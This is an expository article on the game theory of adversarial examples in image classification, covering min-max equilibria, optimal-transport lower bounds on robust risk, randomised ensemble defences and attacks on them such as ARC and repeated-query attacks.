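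The attacker also has a strategy that works without seeing the classifier. It moves the inputs at 0 and at 1 to 0.5 and leaves the others alone. The inputs now at 0.5 are split evenly between the two classes, so every classifier mislabels at least a quarter of all inputs and has a loss of at least 1/4. The cautious classifier and this midpoint attack form a pure equilibrium with a value of 1/4.

At such an equilibrium, the defender loses nothing by publishing the classifier. An attacker who knows the cautious classifier in full can cause a 25% error rate, and one who has never seen it can cause the same rate with the midpoint attack. In the spam game, by contrast, a provider limited to a single filter gains by hiding its choice until the spammer has committed to an attack. Publication may still help an incompetent attacker who would otherwise have chosen badly, but the defender's guarantee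 holds even against the best attack.

### What the guarantee assumes

An equilibrium strategy guarantees an upper limit on the defender's expected loss. This guarantee applies only to the game as specified, and a real system can differ from that game.

The loss has to measure what the defender cares about. In the example, an input moved from 0 to 1 still counts as class −1, although unaltered inputs at 1 belong to class +1. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) contrasts this convention with one that judges the classifier by the true label of the altered input. Under the second convention, a classifier that is right everywhere has zero risk at any budget. If the ordinary classifier above were right at every point on the line, its risk would fall from 1/2 to 0, and the cautious classifier would no longer be the best choice. The usual convention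 is reasonable for images because very small changes rarely alter the true label, but Bartoldson and colleagues' test on people shows that it has limits.

The attacker's strategy set must also include everything a real attacker can do. Suppose the attacker in the example can move inputs by 6. The cautious classifier always mislabels the inputs at 1, and the attacker can make it mislabel those at 10 by moving them to 16 and those at 20 by moving them to 14, so its error rate is 75%. A classifier that always returned −1 would have an error rate of only 50%, so optimising for the wrong budget left the defender worse off than ignoring the input.

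Even with the correct loss and strategy set, a guarantee requires the true worst case or a certified bound on it, because an attack such as PGD may miss the worst case. Finding the best classifier matters less. If a certificate limits a network's error rate to 30%, that limit holds even if an undiscovered network could achieve 25%. The defender needs the global minimum over classifiers only to claim that no better defence exists.

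Zero-sum reasoning also assumes that the players' interests are opposed, but the upper limit on the defender's loss holds even when they are not. The inequality *L*(*h*\*, *a*) ≤ *L*(*h*\*, *a*\*) covers every permitted attack, whatever the attacker's motive. It therefore covers an attacker who miscalculates, acts at random or wants something other than errors, as well as accidental distortions that stay within the budget. However, when interests are not opposed, the defender can no longer be sure that the limit justifies the loss of accuracy. If some alterations would leave the attacker worse off, the defender may be giving up accuracy to prevent attacks that nobody would make, and the equilibrium of the resulting general-sum game may involve a different classifier.

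The min-max solution can be much less accurate than an ordinary classifier when attacks are weak or rare. In the example, the cautious classifier errs on 25% of inputs regardless of what the attacker does. The ordinary classifier errs on none of the unaltered inputs and half of the attacked ones. If a share *s* of inputs comes from a competent attacker, its error rate is *s*/2, which is lower than 25% whenever *s* is below one half. A defender who expects few attacks would therefore prefer the ordinary classifier. But the attacker controls *s* and is likely to raise it if the defender installs a vulnerable classifier. The min-max solution doesn't require the defender to estimate *s*, but robust models lose some accuracy on unaltered images in exchange.

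### A limit on every possible defence

The right-hand inequality, *L*(*h*\*, *a*\*) ≤ *L*(*h*, *a*\*), is useful even without a classifier to propose, because any attack that doesn't depend on the classifier sets a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier. The midpoint attack, for example, proves that no classifier can have an adversarial risk below 1/4 in that game.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found the best limit of this kind for two equally common classes, and Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof the same year. Both papers use couplings. A coupling pairs the members of one class with the members of the other so that every member belongs to exactly one pair. For continuous distributions, it is a joint distribution of *x* and *x′* in which *x* alone follows the first class and *x′* alone follows the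 second. Let *D* be the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the paired points lie more than 2ε apart:

$$D=\min_{\pi}\;\Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\bigl[d(x,x')>2\varepsilon\bigr].$$

The lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve is then

$$R^{*}=\tfrac12\,(1-D).$$

The distance is 2ε because the attacker can move each point in a pair ε towards the other. Two points this close or closer can be moved to the same place, where any label is right for one and wrong for the other. In the best coupling, a share 1 − *D* of the pairs are within this distance, and the classifier errs on half of the inputs in them, so no classifier can have a risk below ½(1 − *D*). With no attacker, ε is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary minimum error rate for two overlapping classes.

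In the example, ε is 1, so the attacker can merge points up to 2 apart. The best coupling pairs the inputs at 0 with those at 1, and the inputs at 10 with those at 20. Half of the pairs are too far apart to merge. No other coupling does better, because no class +1 input is within 2 of those at 10. *D* is therefore 1/2 and the lowest possible risk is 1/4, which the cautious classifier achieves.

Some classifier always reaches the limit, though this is less obvious. Bhagoji and colleagues note that, for finitely many inputs, this is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about pairing. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, and draw a link between two inputs of opposite classes if they are at most 2ε apart. The attacker selects as many links as possible without using any input twice, and moves the two inputs in each linked pair to the same point, which causes one error.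 The defender selects the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one end of every link, and gives up on those inputs. No links remain among the other inputs, so the attacker can't move two of them from opposite classes to the same point, and the classifier can label each one correctly wherever the attacker moves it. By the theorem, the number of links the attacker selects equals the number of inputs the defender gives up, so both players arrive at the same error rate.

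This argument doesn't need a distance between inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues prove their theorem for any rule about what an attacker can turn an input into, subject to technical conditions, and link two inputs if the attacker could turn both into the same thing. The theorem could therefore apply to a malware author who rewrites programs, provided that someone can specify which rewrites are possible.

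Both papers also solve cases with normal distributions. Suppose the two classes are equally common, with means −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Without an attacker, the best classifier divides the line at 0 and misclassifies 2.3% of inputs. An attacker with budget ε can shift each class towards the other by ε, moving their means to −(2 − ε) and 2 − ε. The lowest risk becomes Φ(−(2 − ε)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 15.9% for ε = 1 and 50% for ε = 2, when the two classes coincide and no classifier can do better than random guessing. The best boundary stays at 0 for all smaller budgets, so the robust classifier is as accurate on unaltered inputs as the standard one. In higher dimensions, the best boundary can change with the budget, because a larger ε makes more of the weak features useless to a robust classifier.

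### Bounds for image data

To calculate the limit for real images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They measured the Euclidean distance between every image in one class and every image in the other. A pair scored 1 if its images were more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise, and a standard algorithm found the pairing with the lowest total. Dividing that total by 2,000 gives *D* for the sample.

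They compared the resulting limits with adversarially trained networks on the same data. Training succeeded at the smaller budgets, but the networks still had a higher loss than the theoretical minimum. The difference grew with the budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure corresponds to changing each pixel value by about 7/255. Yet reducing the best possible classifier to chance would take a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, because its two classes are further apart.

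The overlap between these classes therefore doesn't explain why the networks failed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the classes are so well separated that Bhagoji and colleagues considered the limits less interesting and moved them to an appendix. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. That test uses ten classes, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the two-class limits give no reason to think so many errors are unavoidable.

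However, a low limit doesn't show that the defender can train a good robust classifier. The theorem allows any function, including one that memorises the label of the region around each training image. The defender needs a function that a network can represent, that training can find and that works on new images. Computing the limit on a sample also makes it look lower. The best classifier for 4,000 images does at least as well on them as the best classifier for the whole source, so the minimum risk on a sample is, on average, no higher than the true minimum. In high-dimensional data this bias could be large, because a small sample contains few of the close pairs that an attacker could merge.

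The measured gap may also be too small, because Bhagoji and colleagues tested the networks with PGD and a stronger attack might have found more errors. Their experiment shows that the networks of 2019 did not reach the sample minimum, but it does not separate the possible causes. Pydi and Jog made similar calculations for the same three collections and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They report minimum risks above zero, so perfect robust accuracy is sometimes impossible even on the images used for training.

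### Why results on pure equilibria differ

Whether the game has an equilibrium without randomisation depends on how the game is defined, so results that appear to conflict can all be true. Pal and Vidal, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found an equilibrium formed by two familiar methods. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that none exists for their game, and Pydi and Jog later proved that one always exists for theirs.

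| | Defender chooses | Attacker chooses | Cost of attacking | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and Vidal | one shift, added to every input of a fixed classifier | a shift for each input | none | yes, if the boundary is locally flat |
| Pinot and colleagues | almost any two-class classifier | a new position for each input | a penalty for moving inputs | no |
| Pydi and Jog | any two-class classifier | a new distribution for each class | none | yes |

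In Pal and Vidal's game, the classifier is fixed, and its answers on unaltered inputs count as correct. The attacker and the defender each add a change of Euclidean length at most ε to the input, and they do so simultaneously. The attacker may choose a different change for each input, but the defender must use the same one for all of them, because a real defender receives only the altered input. Pal and Vidal also assume that the decision boundary is flat within 2ε of each input.

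When the decision boundary is flat, the attacker should move the input a distance ε directly towards it. This is the fast gradient method, a Euclidean version of the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used. The best direction is the same wherever the defender has shifted the input, so this attack is a best response to every defence. The defender therefore only needs to find the shift that protects the largest share of inputs from this one attack.

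For example, let the boundary be at 0 and ε be 1, with half of the inputs at 0.5 and half at −3. An undefended classifier fails on the inputs at 0.5 because the attacker can move them to −0.5. If the defender adds 0.7 to every input, those at 0.5 move to 1.2 and stay positive after the attack, while those at −3 end up no higher than −1.3, so both groups are safe. The defence has the same effect as moving the boundary to −0.7.

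Pal and Vidal call their equilibrium defence randomised smoothing because it draws at random from all the shifts that protect the largest share of inputs. It is quite different from the Gaussian-noise method of Cohen and colleagues. The randomness is also unnecessary, since Pal and Vidal point out that a single best shift is equally good, which makes the equilibrium pure.

They tested the defence on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, measuring accuracy on a version of each network with an artificially flattened boundary. On MNIST, the defence raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 71.2% under the fast gradient attack, and from 71.9% to 94.0% under PGD. PGD was therefore the weaker attack here, whereas on ordinary networks it is usually much stronger. The experiment confirms the theory for flat boundaries but is weak evidence of how well the defence would protect a real network.

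Pal and Vidal argue that the flatness assumption is reasonable for ReLU networks because their boundaries consist of flat pieces, and the places where the pieces meet have zero volume. But the assumption excludes every input within 2ε of such a place, and these inputs can occupy a large volume. The widely separated peaks that Mądry and colleagues found around single images are also hard to reconcile with a single flat boundary nearby.

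### The attacker's wasted moves

Pinot and colleagues let the defender change the classifier itself, and they acknowledge that this game can have an equilibrium if attacks carry no penalty. In the example above with two normal classes, suppose ε = 1. The attacker shifts every input of class +1 to the left by 1 and every input of class −1 to the right by 1. The classes are now centred at 1 and −1, so the defender's best boundary is still 0. The error rate is 15.9%, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

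Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial. Most of the moves achieve nothing, because they affect inputs that the classifier already mislabels or that are too far from the boundary to cross it. An attacker who wanted to fool an autonomous car this way would have to alter every image its camera might receive. Pinot and colleagues therefore keep the budget ε but subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff. If an error is worth 1, one version subtracts *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, for each moved input. The other penalises the average distance moved.

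Under the first penalty, the attacker moves only the inputs that can cross the boundary. In the example, these are the members of class +1 between 0 and 1 and the members of class −1 between −1 and 0, which together make up 13.6% of all inputs. The attack still raises the error rate to 15.9%, but every input now between 0 and 1 belongs to class −1, and every input between −1 and 0 belongs to class +1. The defender can therefore swap the labels it assigns in those two intervals and reduce the error rate to about 0.1%. The new classifier is so fragile that an attacker who sees it can fool it on half of all inputs. The defender then changes it again, and the players never settle on fixed strategies.

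When the attacker shifts every input, including those it gains nothing directly by moving, the defender can't identify the moved inputs by their position. A penalty removes the moves with no direct benefit, which leaves a gap the defender can exploit. Pinot and colleagues prove that the defender always has some way to do this under either penalty, so no pure equilibrium exists.

They conclude that no deterministic defence can be proof against every attack and that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defence. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that no deterministic classifier remains the best answer to the attack it provokes. A game without an equilibrium may still have a min-max solution, which limits the defender's loss against every permitted attack.

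The disadvantage of moving first can also be small. In the normal example, an attacker who commits first can shift every input despite the penalty. The penalty is at most *λ*, so the attacker secures at least 15.9% minus *λ* against every classifier. A defender who commits first can keep the boundary at 0 and hold the attacker's payoff below 15.9%. The duality gap is therefore smaller than *λ*, or less than one percentage point if *λ* is 0.01. Even a tiny penalty removes the exact equilibrium, but an approximate one remains.

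### Where the existence theorem stops

Pydi and Jog prove that, with no penalty, a pure equilibrium exists for any two classes of inputs described by finitely many numbers, even if one class is more common than the other. They describe this as a sharp contrast with the result of Pinot and colleagues and attribute the difference to the penalty. They say the penalty replaces the budget, but Pinot and colleagues use both. In more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint, Pydi and Jog prove that the duality gap is still zero, but guarantee only an approximate equilibrium. The attacker needs the midpoint to merge two inputs that are 2ε apart.

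In their equilibrium the defender does not randomise, but the attacker may, because it chooses a new distribution for each class and can send identical inputs to different points. Suppose class −1 lies entirely at 0, class +1 lies half at −1.5 and half at 1.5, and ε is 1. The attacker can send half of class −1 to −0.75 and half to 0.75, and move each half of class +1 to the nearer of these points. Every classifier then errs on half of all inputs. If the attacker had to send all of class −1 to one point, at most half of class +1 could reach it, and a defender who knew the point would err on at most a quarter of all inputs.

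The theorem also covers only two classes, and Pydi and Jog consider it unclear how far their equilibrium results extend beyond them. A small example shows how a pure equilibrium can fail to exist with three. Three equally common classes each have one input at a different corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9, and the attacker can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. The attacker can move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, but can't bring all three together, since even the centre is 1.1 from each corner. A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint a single label, so it can protect only one of the three inputs, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. If the attacker commits first, a defender who knows the attack can give each point its most common label. At most two classes can be present at any point, so this defender errs on at most half of the inputs.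 The order of play again affects the risk, so no pure equilibrium exists.

The theorem lets the defender divide the input space into any two regions, but a neural network of fixed size can produce only some of those divisions. Suppose every available network misclassifies some point near a certain image, and the point is different for each network. An attacker who sees the network can move the image to that point, but one who commits first has to guess, and the defender can then choose a network that classifies the attacker's point correctly. An unrestricted defender could classify all these points correctly at once, provided that the attacker could not move an input of the other class to any of them. Restricting the set of classifiers can therefore bring back the duality gap. However, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*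 that, under mild conditions, the gap closes if the defender may choose the classifier at random.

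## Defences that choose a classifier at random

Meunier and colleagues study a game in which the defender draws a classifier at random for each input, as the mail provider did in the spam game. They illustrate the benefit with three points on a line.

### An example with three points

Half of all inputs belong to class −1 and lie at 0. The other half belong to class +1, with equal numbers at −1 and at 1. The attacker may move any input by at most 1. The defender has two linear classifiers. The left classifier returns +1 below −0.5 and −1 everywhere else, and the right classifier returns +1 above 0.5 and −1 everywhere else.

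Without an attack, each classifier mislabels one of the two groups in class +1, which is a quarter of all inputs. The left classifier already mislabels the inputs at 1, and the attacker makes it mislabel the rest by moving those at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0. Its adversarial risk is therefore 1, and by symmetry so is that of the right classifier.

Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose the classifier for each input. The attacker can still make both classifiers wrong on class +1 by moving those inputs to 0, where both return −1. But the attacker must move an input of class −1 either left or right, and in each case only one classifier misclassifies it. The adversarial risk of the mixture is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

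An attacker who commits first also does better by tossing a coin. If it moves every class −1 input to 1, a defender who knows this uses the left classifier and errs only on class +1, a risk of 1/2. If it moves half of them to each side, both classifiers have a risk of 3/4, and so does every mixture of them. Neither player can then gain by deviating, so the two coin tosses form a mixed equilibrium with a value of 3/4. When the defender commits first, the attacker doesn't need to randomise, because moving each input to the worst position for the defender does as much damage as any random attack.

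However, the improvement from 1 to 3/4 depends on the poor choice of classifiers. A classifier that always returns −1 errs only on class +1, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. The defender could get the same result by moving the right classifier's boundary from 0.5 to 3, since no input can get past 2. No mixture of classifiers can do better, because an attacker who moves every class +1 input to 0 makes the two classes identical, and every classifier then errs on half of the inputs.

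### When randomness can help

In any two-class game where attacks carry no penalty, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as a given mixture. Suppose the mixture returns +1 at position *x* with probability *h*(*x*). For each threshold *t* between 0 and 1, there is a deterministic classifier that returns +1 wherever *h*(*x*) is above *t*. Suppose also that an input belongs to class −1 and the highest value of *h* the attacker can reach is 0.3. The mixture then errs with probability 0.3, and the threshold classifier errs only if *t* is below 0.3, as it is for 30% of thresholds. The same reasoning works for class +1 with the labels exchanged. The average adversarial risk over all thresholds therefore equals the mixture's risk, so at least one threshold does as well as the mixture or better.

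In the three-point example, *h* is 1/2 in the two outer regions and 0 between them. Thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that returns +1 in both outer regions and has an adversarial risk of 1. Higher thresholds give the constant classifier, which has a risk of 1/2. The average risk is 3/4, as expected.

However, the threshold classifier may not belong to the set the defender started with. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) examines when a randomised ensemble, meaning a set of classifiers from which the defender draws one for each input, beats every classifier in the set. It also describes a larger set of deterministic classifiers that includes one that matches the ensemble. That classifier takes more compute, because computing *h*(*x*) means running every network in the ensemble, while the ensemble runs only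 one.

With three or more classes, randomness can help even a defender who is free to use any classifier. In the triangle example, where the attacker can merge any two of three classes but never all three, every deterministic classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 2/3. The defender can reduce the risk to 1/2 by ranking the classes, returning the higher-ranked class at any point the attacker could reach from two of them, and tossing a coin to decide whether to reverse the ranking. Each input then gets the correct label with probability at least 1/2, wherever the attacker moves it. The gain grows with the number of classes. Ten points, one per class, can all lie 1.9 apart in nine dimensions. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of them, so its risk is at least 9/10, while the coin toss keeps the risk at 1/2. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial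 Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) apply graph theory to the multiclass case and conclude that randomisation can be crucial.

Real image classes may not overlap in this way. Meunier and colleagues prove that if two classes are more than 2ε apart, assigning each input to the nearer class avoids every error, so a mixture cannot do better. For well-separated images, the argument for mixing therefore depends on the limits of the networks that defenders can train in practice.

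A penalty for attacking changes the two-class result. Pinot and colleagues prove that in their game, a mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier. They construct the mixture by combining that classifier with the best response to the optimal attack on it. The threshold argument fails here because randomizing can deter an attacker who faces a penalty. Suppose the penalty for altering an input is 0.2 and the attacker gains 1 from an error. The attacker will alter an input that is certain to fool a deterministic classifier, but not one that would fool only a classifier the defender uses 10% of the time, because the expected gain is then just 0.1.

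### The theorem and its assumptions

Write *μ* for the defender's distribution over classifiers, *Q* for a distribution of inputs that the attacker can produce within the budget, and ℓ for the loss. Meunier and colleagues prove that

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\theta,x',y)\bigr]\;=\;\max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\theta,x',y)\bigr],$$

where the defender draws the classifier *θ* from *μ* and the altered input *x′* with its label *y* comes from *Q*. The symbol inf means the lowest value the defender can approach, whether or not any mixture attains it. The duality gap is therefore zero for any number of classes and any set of classifiers that meets the conditions below.

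The proof extends von Neumann's theorem to infinitely many strategies. The expected loss is linear in each player's distribution, and the attacker's set of distributions is convex and compact. Convex means that a random choice between two permitted attacks is also permitted. Compact means, roughly, that a sequence of ever better attacks has a limit that is also permitted.

The conditions are mild for image classifiers. The loss must lie between zero and some fixed maximum, which is true of the error rate but not of cross-entropy unless it is capped. It must also be upper semicontinuous, meaning the loss at a point is never below the limit of the losses as inputs approach it. For two classes, the error rate satisfies this if the network's score varies continuously with the input and a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

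Under these conditions the attacker has an optimal strategy but the defender may not, so the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria in general. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender has finitely many classifiers, and in some cases where the defender has infinitely many.

These results don't imply that a mixture will be much better than a single network. The game's value can equal the lowest risk of a deterministic classifier, and Meunier and colleagues leave open exactly when randomisation is necessary.

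### Finding the weights

Suppose the defender already has *L* trained classifiers and only has to choose the odds. The adversarial risk is a convex function of these weights, so a search that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Meunier and colleagues' first algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Find the attacker's best response to the current mixture.
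2. Measure the loss of each classifier on the altered inputs.
3. Reduce each weight in proportion to that classifier's loss, then adjust the weights to the nearest set that is non-negative and adds up to 1.

In the three-point example, the weights might start at 0.7 on the left classifier and 0.3 on the right. The attacker moves the class −1 inputs to −1, which fools the left classifier. The left classifier then has a loss of 1 and the right one a loss of 0.5. With a step size of 0.2, the weights fall to 0.5 and 0.2, and the adjustment raises them to 0.65 and 0.35. This lowers the adversarial risk from 0.85 to 0.825, and further steps bring the weights close to the even mixture.

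After *T* rounds, the best mixture so far has a risk within 2*δ* + 2*M*√(*L*/*T*) of the lowest possible, where *M* is the maximum loss and *δ* is the error in the losses that the attack yields. With two classifiers (*L* = 2), the error rate as the loss (*M* = 1) and an exact attack (*δ* = 0), 800 rounds guarantee a risk within 0.1 of the lowest possible.

The difficulty is computing the exact attack, because the simple formula for a single linear classifier's worst permitted input doesn't extend to a mixture of linear classifiers. Finding the direction that fools as many of them as possible is equivalent to fitting a linear classifier with the fewest errors. That problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method solves every case.

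The second algorithm avoids the search by replacing the maximum loss with a smooth approximation, *α* times the logarithm of the average of *e*^(loss/*α*) over a sample of permitted perturbations. The approximation approaches the maximum as *α* shrinks. For two perturbations with losses of 0 and 1, it gives 0.62 when *α* is 1 and 0.93 when *α* is 0.1. But the bound on the sampling error grows as *e*^(*M*/*α*), where *M* is the largest possible loss. In the image experiments *α* was 0.001, so if *M* is 1 the factor is *e*^1000 and the bound is useless. Uniform samples also rarely contain a damaging perturbation in high dimensions, so Meunier and colleagues used short PGD attacks instead.

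They first tried the method on points in a plane, with class −1 around the origin and class +1 in two clusters, one on each side. The classifiers were ten random lines with a training error below 40%. The best mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best single line once the budget exceeded 2. The experiment essentially repeats the three-point example. The 40% limit excluded any classifier that ignores its input.

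### The test on CIFAR-10

For neural networks, Meunier and colleagues trained the members of the mixture together. At each training step, they attacked the current mixture with 10 iterations of PGD and updated one randomly chosen network on the altered images. They occasionally updated the mixture's weights too. The theory doesn't guarantee that this finds the best mixture, because the loss isn't a convex function of a network's parameters.

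One experiment compared mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks, a common medium-sized architecture, with a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The mixtures' robust accuracy was just over 1 percentage point higher than the single network's, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve times with four.

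It is hard to tell whether such a small gain is due to chance. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the sampling error of each accuracy is about half a percentage point. Each result is also the better of two runs, and the researchers chose which training checkpoint to keep by measuring robust accuracy on the test images. They say the cost of the experiments makes precise conclusions difficult.

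Under a 20-step PGD attack, a mixture of five networks was most robust at the end of training. Under a stronger attack, its robust accuracy was 45.3% at that point and 47.6% about halfway through, so choosing a version by its results under the weaker attack would have meant choosing the less robust one. Both figures are far below the 75% robust accuracy of the best single network on RobustBench.

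### Mixtures of existing defences

A defender can mix existing defences instead of training new networks. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, modelled this as a finite game like the one with two spam filters. They measured how well each defence withstood each attack, put the results in a table, and solved for the equilibrium odds by linear programming, a standard method that is fast for tables of this size.

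Some of the defences applied random transformations to the image, some used adversarial training, and others relied on unusual architectures. Adversarial examples made for one defence often failed against the others, and across eight defences only 21.62% transferred on average. The researchers therefore added an attack that combines the gradients of several defences to fool them all at once.

| | Best single defence | Mixture | Mixture with detection |
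|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 45% | 63% | 82.31% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images | – | 96.2% | 82.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy | 11% | 24.5% | 57.40% |
| Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images | – | 72.6% | 67.3% |

In the last column, the defender may also label an image "adversarial" when the networks disagree, and an attack succeeds only if the defence returns a wrong ordinary label. A defence that labelled every image "adversarial" would have a robust accuracy of 100%, so the 82.31% isn't comparable with the 45%. To discourage this, the game includes unaltered images as one of the attacks. The increase from 45% to 63% is the fairer measure of what mixing achieved.

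Even that increase depends on the list of attacks, because Rathbun and colleagues define robustness as the lowest accuracy under any attack in their study. One more attack can remove the benefit of mixing. In the spam game, the provider could guarantee an error rate of no more than 50% with filter B alone and 35% by mixing. Suppose a spammer discovers a third attack that causes 50% errors on both filters. Every mixture then has a worst-case error rate of at least 50%, so mixing no longer improves on filter B alone.

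### Stronger attacks on randomised ensembles

This is roughly what happened to the ensembles that Pinot and colleagues proposed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) rebuilt them with pairs of networks. They trained the first network adversarially in the usual way and the second on adversarial examples made for the first, then chose the odds of using each network that gave the highest robust accuracy. With those odds, the defender used the first network about 90% of the time.

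Pinot and colleagues had tested the ensembles with an adaptive version of PGD that tries to maximise the expected loss, which is the average of the networks' losses weighted by each network's probability of being chosen. This follows standard advice, such as Carlini and colleagues' recommendation that attackers of a randomised defence search for inputs that work across many draws. But the networks' average cross-entropy is a poor measure of how many of them misclassify an input.

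The three-point example shows how this can mislead an attacker. Let the left classifier's score be −*x* − 0.5 and the right one's *x* − 0.5, and consider the class +1 input at 1. If the attacker moves it to 0, both classifiers are wrong by a small margin, and the average cross-entropy is 0.97. If the attacker moves it to 2, the left classifier is wrong by a large margin but the right one is correct, and the average is 1.39. An attack that maximises the average therefore moves the input to 2 and fools only one classifier. Over all inputs, even an attack that maximised the average exactly would give an adversarial risk of 1/2, while the true risk is 3/4.

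Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, counts errors instead. It takes the networks in order of their probability of being chosen, estimates the shortest path across each one's decision boundary, and adds a step in that direction while staying within the budget. It keeps the step only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers, if every member labels an input correctly and some permitted change fools at least one of them, ARC finds such a change, though not necessarily the most damaging one.

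| Data and budget (ℓ∞) | Single network, PGD | Pair, expected-loss PGD | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under ARC, the apparent gain becomes a loss on all four datasets, and Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same for five architectures on CIFAR-10. They also varied the probability of choosing each network, using ARC throughout, and robust accuracy was highest when the defence always used the first one.

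A short calculation could have exposed the problem without a new attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduces the first network's accuracy to 45.66%. Attacking only that network would limit the pair's accuracy to 0.9 × 45.66% + 10%, or about 51%, even if the second network classified every image correctly. The reported 61.1% is well above this, so the adaptive attack must have been weaker than a plain attack on one network. The pair's 40.71% accuracy under ARC is close to 0.9 × 45.66%, or 41.1%, which is what it would score if the second network misclassified every attacked image.

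Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested an ensemble of three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks made for another member but none of those made for itself. When each network was chosen with equal probability, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 43.36% under the expected-loss attack and 14.88% under ARC. Resistance to attacks on the other members is therefore weak evidence that the ensemble will withstand an attack on all three together.

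These results don't contradict Meunier and colleagues' theorem, which is only about the best mixture. But they cast doubt on the gain of one percentage point on CIFAR-10, because Meunier and colleagues also attacked the expected loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag did not test that mixture, whose classifiers were trained jointly against attacks on the whole mixture. Rathbun and colleagues' blended attack also combines gradients and may have a similar weakness.

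The gain from any ensemble is also limited. If each of *L* networks has some permitted change that fools it on a given image, the attacker can always target the network most likely to be chosen, so the ensemble errs on that image with probability at least 1/*L*. Two networks can at best halve the errors on images where both are vulnerable, and only if no single change fools both. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) studies when such ensembles are useful and how to train them.

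### What retries do

So far the attacker has had one attempt per input, but many real attackers can try again. A spammer, for example, needs only one copy of a message to get through. If the defender draws a new classifier at random for each attempt, every retry gives the attacker another chance of facing a classifier that the input fools.

In the three-point example, the attacker always succeeds on class +1 and succeeds on class −1 with probability 1/2 per attempt. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts, averaged over all inputs, is

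$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac1{2^{n}}\Bigr)=1-\frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}.$$

The risk is 0.75 with one attempt, 0.875 with two and about 0.98 with five. The constant classifier's risk stays at 0.5 however often the attacker tries. In the triangle example, a second attempt raises the mixture's risk from 1/2 to 3/4, which is higher than a deterministic classifier's 2/3.

An attacker can resubmit the same altered input until a randomised classifier mislabels it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If the classifier labels the input correctly with probability *p*, it does so *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*. The attacker needs only the answer to each attempt, not the model's parameters or a new perturbation.

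How much an attacker gains by retrying depends on how much the defence's result on each image varies between attempts. If a defence is right 60% of the time on every image, its chance of withstanding ten independent attempts on an image is only 0.6%. A defence that is always right on 60% of images and always wrong on the rest has the same accuracy at the first attempt, and retrying doesn't lower it.

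Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attack attempts affect randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies that is random in practice. They compared a version that draws fresh noise for each query with one that reuses the same noise. The version with fresh noise was less robust to repeated attempts at every number of copies they tried, including the usual 100.

If the attacker can retry, the payoff changes, and the equilibrium of the one-attempt game no longer gives the right probabilities for choosing each classifier. With unlimited attempts, an attacker succeeds on an input if any classifier in use is vulnerable on it, so the mixture is at least as vulnerable as its worst member. A mixture is more useful when attempts are few or failure has serious consequences for the attacker, for example if one failure alerts the operator or closes the account.

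### Fixing the draw

The defender can keep retries from helping the attacker by drawing a classifier once and keeping it. One way is to compute the random number from the image with a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same classifier. But an attacker can still retry by slightly changing one pixel, which produces a new draw. The key must stay secret, because an attacker who could compute the draw would look for an altered image that is assigned to a classifier it can fool.

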